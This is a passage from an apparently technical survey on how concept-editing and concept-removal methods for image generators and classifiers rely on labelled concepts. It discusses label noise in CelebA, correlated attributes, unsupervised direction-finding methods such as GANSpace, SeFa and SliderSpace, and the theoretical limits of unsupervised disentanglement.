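*Explaining in Style* (Lang, Gandelsman and colleagues, 2021) introduces StylEx, a method that doesn't need a list of concepts in advance. It trains a StyleGAN together with the classifier, so that the style channels capture what affects the classifier's predictions. It then finds the channels that change the prediction most. People compare pictures before and after each change and name the difference. They have recognised meaningful attributes for classifiers of animals, faces, leaves and retinal images.

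But people can only name the changes they notice, and a classifier may respond to others. Bau and colleagues illustrate this with an attack on a scene classifier. Adding a pattern too faint to see made the classifier label a photograph of a ski resort as a bedroom. Its units for snow, mountains, houses and trees became less active, while its units for beds, heads and sofas, none of which were in the photograph, became more active. If a generator's edit opens a person's mouth and also adds such a pattern, the researcher will attribute the whole effect on the classifier to the mouth.

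These methods are closest to practical use in medicine, where a classifier that relies on the wrong evidence could harm patients. *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI and the expertise of physicians* (DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, 2023) examined five classifiers that distinguish melanomas from harmless lookalikes. A generative model altered pictures of skin until the classifier's prediction changed, and dermatologists described the differences. Some differences were medically relevant, such as the pattern of pigment in the mole, but others should not affect the prediction, such as the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph.

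Such an audit can suggest what a classifier relies on, but if an edit changes both the pigment and the colour balance, the audit can't show which one changed the prediction. The researcher could separate some of these effects by pasting only the altered mole back into the original photograph, much as GANPaint restores everything outside the brush stroke. If the prediction still differs from the original, something in the mole is responsible. Otherwise, the classifier was probably responding to the surrounding skin or to the photograph as a whole.

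## Why the methods depend on labelled concepts, and attempts to do without them

The audit of skin classifiers began without a list of concepts, but it still needed dermatologists to describe what the generator had changed. Most removal methods need human labels earlier and more often. Labels can be used to specify the concept, to locate it in the model, and to detect whether it has been removed.

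| Method | Specifying the concept | Locating it | Measuring the removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAN Dissection | A class in the segmentation network's vocabulary | That network's masks | The same network's masks |
| InterFaceGAN | A CelebA attribute | A classifier trained on CelebA | A classifier trained on CelebA |
| SAeUron | An object or style in UnlearnCanvas | Prompts with and without the concept | A classifier trained on UnlearnCanvas |
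| ESD | A name | The model's response to the name | An object classifier, a nudity detector or human raters |

ESD depends on captions even though the user supplies only a word, because the model learned that word from captioned pictures. If captions rarely mention a concept, there may be no word for ESD to use.

### When one detector both finds and measures a concept

In GAN Dissection, the segmentation network labels the units, guides the search for the 20 to ablate, and counts the tree pixels that remain. Suppose this network recognises trees only by their leaves, and the search is choosing between two sets of units. One set draws whole trees, and ablating it lowers tree cover from 10% of the pixels to 1%. The other draws only leaves, and ablating it strips every tree bare, so the network finds no trees. The search therefore picks the leaf units, and the measured reduction in trees is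 100%, although every trunk and branch is still there.

This failure cannot show up in the score, because the search and the measurement both miss the same things. A person would notice bare trees at once, but might well miss a subtler failure, such as small trees left in the background.

A detector can also find things that aren't there. The segmentation network labelled parts of distorted bedroom images from an older GAN as sky, ground and buildings. Bau and colleagues removed many of these false labels by ignoring units whose images had an FID of 55 or more.

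One remedy is to measure with a different detector. In *Interpretable Generative Models through Post-hoc Concept Bottlenecks*, Kulkarni and colleagues trained their concept autoencoder with labels from one set of classifiers and tested it with another. They also asked people to check two concepts. With one version of the method, 65.9% of attempts to add a smile succeeded according to the classifier, and 77.3% according to people. With another version, 26.9% of attempts to edit a picture to show a woman succeeded according to the classifier, and 19.9% according to people. The two measures broadly agree, but neither is consistently higher.

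A second detector helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two classifiers trained on the same labels are likely to learn the same systematic errors from those labels, even if their architectures differ.

### Missing, wrong and disputed labels

A method that matches units to a list of concepts can't find a concept that isn't on the list, as with the GAN unit that draws letterbox bars. Even when the concept is listed, its unit can get a label that leads to the wrong prediction. In a living-room GAN, people and the segmentation network used the same word for only 104 of the 154 units that both could label. Most of the other labels were close, such as "curtain" from the network where people wrote "window". But if ablating that unit removes a window, the result counts as a success if the unit is labelled "window" and a side effect if it is labelled "curtain".

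CelebA, which supplied the labels for much of the work on faces, shows how unreliable labels can be. It has 202,599 photographs, each marked yes or no for 40 attributes. In Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, two people independently labelled 1,000 of these photographs again. They agreed at least 95% of the time on only 12 of the 40 attributes. The researchers also found 5,068 pairs of duplicate faces in the dataset and checked whether both copies had the same labels. The table gives the results for the eight CelebA concepts used to test concept layers:

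| Concept | Photographs on which two people disagreed (of 1,000) | Duplicate pairs with contradictory labels (of 5,068) |
|---|---|---|
| High cheekbones | 512 | 343 |
| Attractive | 377 | 482 |
| Wavy hair | 299 | 441 |
| Heavy makeup | 181 | 249 |
| Smiling | 141 | 196 |
| Wearing lipstick | 133 | 159 |
| Male | 23 | 12 |
| Mouth slightly open | 17 | 178 |

The two people agreed on "high cheekbones" slightly less often than if they had guessed at random, and they reached 95% agreement only on "male" and "mouth slightly open". A generator that successfully adds "high cheekbones" has learned to produce images that a classifier gives that label, but it is unclear what a person should expect to see in them.

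People agree almost perfectly on whether a mouth is open, but many of the labels are wrong. Wu and colleagues checked about 500 photographs with each label and found that 20.9% of the mouths labelled as not open were in fact open, while the opposite error occurred in 1.6%. A classifier trained on these labels may therefore learn to count slightly open mouths as closed. An edit meant to close mouths could then be scored as a complete success even if it left some slightly open.

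Some other attributes have higher error rates. The labels were wrong for 43.4% of the people marked as bald and 57.4% of those marked as having a goatee, but only 3.0% of those marked as wearing glasses. In a separate check, *MAAD-Face* (2020) estimated that CelebA's labels were 85% accurate across all attributes.

A clearer definition would settle some disagreements. The two people disagreed about glasses in only three photographs, and in all three the glasses were on top of the head. Some pictures have no right answer, such as when a microphone hides the mouth, so Wu and colleagues added a third label for information that is not visible. But no definition would make people agree on who is attractive without replacing the concept with something else, such as the average of many ratings. Artistic style has a similar problem, since people in ESD's user study could not reliably tell similar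 artists apart.

Better labels also take a lot of work. CelebA has about 8.1 million labels, which would take 2,250 hours at one second each. Correcting the open-mouth label alone required people to look at 60,858 photographs, even with classifiers to narrow the search. Labelling medical images also requires specialists. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) note in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* that labelling examples by hand is often too costly or impossible.

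### Accurate labels for correlated concepts

CelebA's labels for glasses are fairly accurate, but the direction they produce also changes gender and age. Shen and Zhou (2020), in *Closed-Form Factorization of Latent Semantics in GANs*, moved 2,000 generated faces along InterFaceGAN's glasses direction and scored them again. The gender score rose by 0.37, more than the glasses score, which rose by 0.24. The age score rose by 0.19.

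An example from Yeh and colleagues shows how this happens. Suppose that 90% of the cats in a dataset are white and 90% of the dogs are black. Let the first coordinate be 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog, and the second be 1 for white and −1 for black. The average cat is then at (1, 0.8) and the average dog at (−1, −0.8). Moving in the direction from the average cat to the average dog changes colour almost as much as it changes the animal, although every label is correct.

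Using equal numbers of black and white animals of each kind would fix this, but only if someone has labelled the colours. The same applies to every other property that differs between the cats and the dogs, including those nobody has noticed.

### Changing the labelled dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) used the same method to explain the same scene-classifying network twice, once with labelled pictures from ADE20k and once with labelled pictures from Pascal. Of 123 units labelled with both sets, 60 received very different labels. Unit 239 matched pool tables in ADE20k and horses in Pascal, and unit 257 matched tents in one and buses in the other.

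A unit can only match concepts that appear in the pictures. Dogs appear in 12% of the Pascal pictures but in 0.5% of the ADE20k pictures, so a unit that responds to dogs might look like a dog unit in Pascal and like something else in ADE20k. Some units may also respond to several concepts, but that doesn't seem to be the main reason the labels differ, because the label from one set usually scored below the match threshold in the other.

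They also learned a direction for each of 32 concepts from each dataset. Both versions recognised their concepts well, but the average cosine between them was below 0.1, meaning they were nearly orthogonal. Neither direction need be wrong, because a network can carry the same information along several directions, as with the two glasses directions in StyleGAN. But removing the concept along the ADE20k direction might leave it easy to read along the Pascal one.

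These results come from a classifier, whereas GAN Dissection has the advantage of testing units on the generator's own pictures. Its labels still come from outside the generator, because the segmentation network learned them from ADE20k. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend labelled data that resembles the network's training data. ADE20k consists of scenes, so it is a reasonable choice for generators of churches and living rooms but would be a poor one for a generator of faces.

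Adding more concepts to the list only partly solves the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues asked people to mark which listed concepts appeared in a picture. Participants recognised 71.7% of the concepts present when the list had 8 concepts, but only 56.8% when it had 32. Most participants also preferred lists of no more than 32 concepts, far fewer than the hundreds that GAN Dissection uses.

### Directions without labels

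Other methods let the generator propose directions and leave people to name them. GANSpace, from Härkönen, Hertzmann and colleagues (2020), in *GANSpace*, uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. For StyleGAN, they draw a million random inputs, convert each into the intermediate vector w, and run PCA on the results. An edit then moves w along one or more of the components:

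$$w' = w + Vx$$

The columns of V are the components, and x contains one slider value for each. For StyleGAN2 faces, the largest component mainly changes gender, while the next one mixes gender with head rotation. Applying the second component only to the first three layers gives a much purer rotation.

This step again requires people. A generator with 18 layers has 171 possible ranges of consecutive layers, so the first 20 components alone allow 3,420 different edits. Härkönen and colleagues built an interface with sliders that lets a user try these combinations and name the useful ones. They call this a one-time labelling effort. It takes much less work than labelling thousands of faces, and it can reveal edits that nobody would have thought to ask for.

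But an edit's name may describe only the part of the change the user noticed. Making a car "sportier" also put it on an open road, and rotating a dog's head often opened its mouth. An edit called "wrinkles" aged adults but did almost nothing to children, so a user who tried it only on children would have given it another name or none.

SeFa, the method of Shen and Zhou, doesn't even need sample images. Many generators begin by computing y = Az + b from the random input z. Moving z a distance α along a direction n therefore adds αAn to y, whatever the picture. SeFa looks for the direction of length 1 that changes y most:

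$$n^*=\arg\max_{n^Tn=1}\|An\|^2$$

The solutions are the eigenvectors of AᵀA with the largest eigenvalues. For example, if A multiplies the first coordinate by 3 and leaves the second unchanged, SeFa ranks (1, 0) first, because (1, 0) changes y three times as much as (0, 1). *OptGAN* (2022) shows that SeFa is roughly PCA on the generator's weights, whereas GANSpace applies PCA to latent vectors.

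SeFa takes less than a second and found directions for hair style and brightness, for which InterFaceGAN had no classifier. But it relies on the assumption that important concepts cause large changes, and glasses do not. Its closest direction to glasses raised the gender score by 0.55, the age score by 0.46 and the glasses score by only 0.09. InterFaceGAN's labelled direction for glasses is also far from clean, but much better.

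Shen and Zhou could discover this failure only because they had labels. The scores came from an attribute classifier they trained on CelebA. For concepts without a classifier, they asked ten people to judge whether a direction had a recognisable meaning.

### Letting a vision-language model choose and name the directions

Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *SliderSpace*, extend the search for directions to diffusion models. The user supplies a prompt, such as "picture of a monster", and the model draws about 5,000 versions of it. CLIP turns each picture into a vector, and PCA finds the main directions among these vectors. For each direction v_i, training then adds a small set of adjustable weights to the generator, called a slider, with the loss

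$$1-\cos(\Delta\phi_i,v_i)$$

where Δφ_i is the change that the slider causes in the picture's CLIP vector. If v_i is (1, 0) and the slider moves the vector by (0.3, 0.4), the cosine is 0.6 and the loss is 0.4. Training continues until the slider mostly moves pictures in its own direction. Finally, a language model that accepts images, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, looks at pairs of pictures with and without each slider and names the difference.

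The method finds 64 directions in under two hours on one processor. When it split "artwork in the style of a famous artist" into sliders, participants judged grids of the resulting pictures more useful than grids of pictures prompted with real artists' names in 63% of comparisons, and more diverse in 54%. The real names came from a list of 4,388 artists that a community had assembled by manual search, so the 64 sliders matched their diversity with considerably less effort.

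*Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls* (2026) replaced GANSpace with SliderSpace because the axes needed to have recognisable meanings, and many of GANSpace's directions mix several concepts.

Human choices still shape SliderSpace's directions. A person chooses the prompt, and CLIP, which learned from pictures with captions, determines which differences count as large. Gandikota and colleagues acknowledge that CLIP may not capture culturally specific or subtle artistic concepts. A different encoder can produce different directions. FaceNet, a network for recognising faces, gave finer control over facial appearance.

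The sliders also don't necessarily correspond to individual artists. This matters little to someone exploring styles, but an artist who wants a particular style removed may find that no slider represents it. Identifying that style would then require labels again, either the artist's name or pictures of their work.

CLIP can also label pictures from a fixed list of concepts. Kulkarni and colleagues compared three sources of labels for training their concept autoencoder on a StyleGAN2 face generator. The last column shows a slower edit that searches for a suitable change to each picture's internal values.

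| Source of labels | Concepts predicted correctly (%) | Successful edits (%) | Successful edits with search (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, given only the concepts' names | 67.3 | 20.6 | 29.2 |
| CLIP with 128 labelled photographs | 76.1 | 21.5 | 38.7 |
| Classifiers trained on human labels | 86.0 | 40.3 | 61.7 |

Replacing human labels with CLIP roughly halves the success rate. Just 128 labelled photographs recover some of the loss when the edit uses a search, but very little when it doesn't.

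The comparison probably makes CLIP look somewhat worse than it is. The classifiers used to measure success were trained on human labels, and the eight concepts include high cheekbones, attractiveness and arched eyebrows, on which the two people in the CelebA study often disagreed. If CLIP and the dataset differ on which faces are attractive, the test counts the difference as CLIP's mistake. A classifier trained on similar labels has an advantage because its standard for "attractive" matches the test's.

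Machine labelling also doesn't help with concepts missing from the list. Kulkarni and colleagues note, for example, that no automatic measure can easily detect whether adding a smile also changes a person's hair colour.

### Dictionaries of unnamed concepts

A sparse autoencoder learns its features without labels, but SAeUron needs prompts to match those features to concepts. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2024) uses a generator to make this kind of matching easier for people. Its method, VisCoIN, explains an image classifier with a dictionary of concepts that it learns without concept labels.

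VisCoIN turns a photograph into a small number of concept values. It uses these to predict the classifier's output and to produce a latent vector from which an existing generator redraws the photograph. Training rewards accurate predictions and faithful reconstructions while keeping most concept values near zero. To find out what a concept represents, a user raises or lowers its value and watches how the picture changes.

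This shows more than the usual approach of looking at the photographs that activate a concept most. Ten photographs of yellow-headed birds may share many features besides their heads, but seeing only the head turn yellow in a picture leaves fewer possible meanings for the concept. Parekh and colleagues called one concept "yellow-colored head" after seeing such changes, and marked the relevant areas by hand.

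The result still depends on the viewer, because someone who studies birds might recognise a particular species in the same change. The dictionary depends on labels too, because VisCoIN learns to reproduce the output of a classifier trained on labelled classes. If no class depends on the colour of a bird's feet, that part of the training does nothing to make the dictionary include that colour. Sinha and Zhang consider concepts learned without labels less trustworthy in general, because nobody controls what they represent and users have to work out their meaning.

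Yeh and colleagues describe a compromise in which software proposes directions and experts name the ones they recognise. This reduces labelling, but the experts can still confirm only concepts they recognise.

### Why images alone do not reveal the concepts

Each of these methods assumes something about which directions matter, such as that they cause large changes or that only a few are active at once. *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (Locatello, Bauer and colleagues, 2018) proves that no method can avoid an assumption of this kind.

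The simplest case is a generator G with two independent random inputs. Let z₁ set a person's age and z₂ the thickness of their glasses. Both inputs are Gaussian, with the joint density

$$p(z_1,z_2)=\frac{1}{2\pi}\,e^{-(z_1^2+z_2^2)/2}$$

This depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotating the inputs doesn't change it. A rotation by 45 degrees gives two new inputs:

$$u_1=\frac{z_1+z_2}{\sqrt2}\qquad\qquad u_2=\frac{z_2-z_1}{\sqrt2}$$

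These are also independent and Gaussian. A second generator could receive u₁ and u₂, rotate them back into z₁ and z₂, and run G. It would draw the same pictures as the first generator, with the same probabilities. But raising u₁ by 1 raises both z₁ and z₂ by 0.71, so the person becomes older and the glasses thicker. Each input to the second generator therefore controls a mixture of the two concepts, rather than one concept as in the first.

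A researcher who has only the pictures can't tell which of the two generators produced them, however many pictures there are. Any rotation of the inputs gives another such generator, so there are infinitely many. Locatello and colleagues prove that the same problem arises for two or more independent inputs, and for other distributions. Inputs spread evenly over a square, for instance, can be stretched into Gaussian ones, rotated and squeezed back.

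Someone who also has the generator's weights can see how it uses its inputs. But both generators fit the training images equally well, so the images alone don't make training more likely to produce the one with separate concepts. Any such bias has to come from the architecture or the training method. This may be why StyleGAN's style channels separate attributes much better than its random input does.

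Such preferences could still work in practice despite the theorem. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images, using six methods designed to separate concepts. The random seed and the settings affected the results more than the choice of method. The researchers also found no reliable way to pick the good models without the true labels, even by reusing settings that had worked on another dataset.

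These were small variational autoencoders, so the numbers are weak evidence about modern generators, but the difficulty of choosing a model is more general. Without labels, a researcher may have a model that separates concepts well and be unable to recognise it. *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a longer version of the study, reports that different measures of separation do not always agree, so the choice isn't always clear even with labels.

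### Extra assumptions and weak labels

PCA avoids the rotation problem by assuming that the concepts vary by different amounts and are uncorrelated. Suppose that in some internal space age has a variance of 4 and glasses a variance of 1. If the two are uncorrelated, the first component is exactly age. If their correlation is 0.5, the first component becomes (0.96, 0.29), which mixes some glasses into age. If they are uncorrelated but have equal variances, every direction has the same variance, so PCA cannot single out either concept.

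A different assumption, that the concepts are independent and not Gaussian, works even when the variances are equal. Suppose age and glasses are independent and each spread evenly between −1 and 1, so the points fill a square. Rotating the square by 45 degrees turns it into a diamond, in which u₂ has to be 0 whenever u₁ is at its maximum. The new inputs are therefore not independent, and a method that looks for independent directions can recover the original ones. This method, linear independent component analysis, also requires that the data combine the concepts linearly. Locatello and colleagues note that similar guarantees generally fail for nonlinear combinations such as pictures.

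Searching for statistically independent directions in StyleGAN2's intermediate space would identify concepts only if the concepts themselves were independent. Older people wear glasses more often, so the directions found need not correspond to age and glasses. This problem remains even though the space otherwise seems suited to such a search, since Härkönen and colleagues found that its principal coordinates are nearly independent and not quite Gaussian.

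Pairs of pictures provide information that single pictures cannot. If two pictures of a person differ only in the thickness of the glasses, their inputs differ by (0, d) in the first generator and by (0.71d, 0.71d) in the rotated one. In both cases the difference points along the generator's glasses direction, so a researcher who can recover the inputs can find that direction without knowing which generator made the pictures. Nobody has to label the pictures, as long as each pair differs in only one concept. Locatello and colleagues mention video as a natural source of related pictures, since neighbouring frames share most of their content.

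A few ordinary labels can also be enough if the model has already separated the concepts reasonably well. For example, it took only a handful of examples to find StyleGAN2's channels for grey hair. But this depends on the model as much as on the labels. In the space where StyleGAN's age direction included glasses, even 20,000 labelled faces were not enough to separate age from glasses.

Pairs and small sets of examples greatly reduce the labelling, but someone still has to decide what should differ between the images, as with VisualErase's pairs for Van Gogh's style. Even for glasses, whoever makes the pair has to decide whether the frames' shadow on the cheek is part of the concept.
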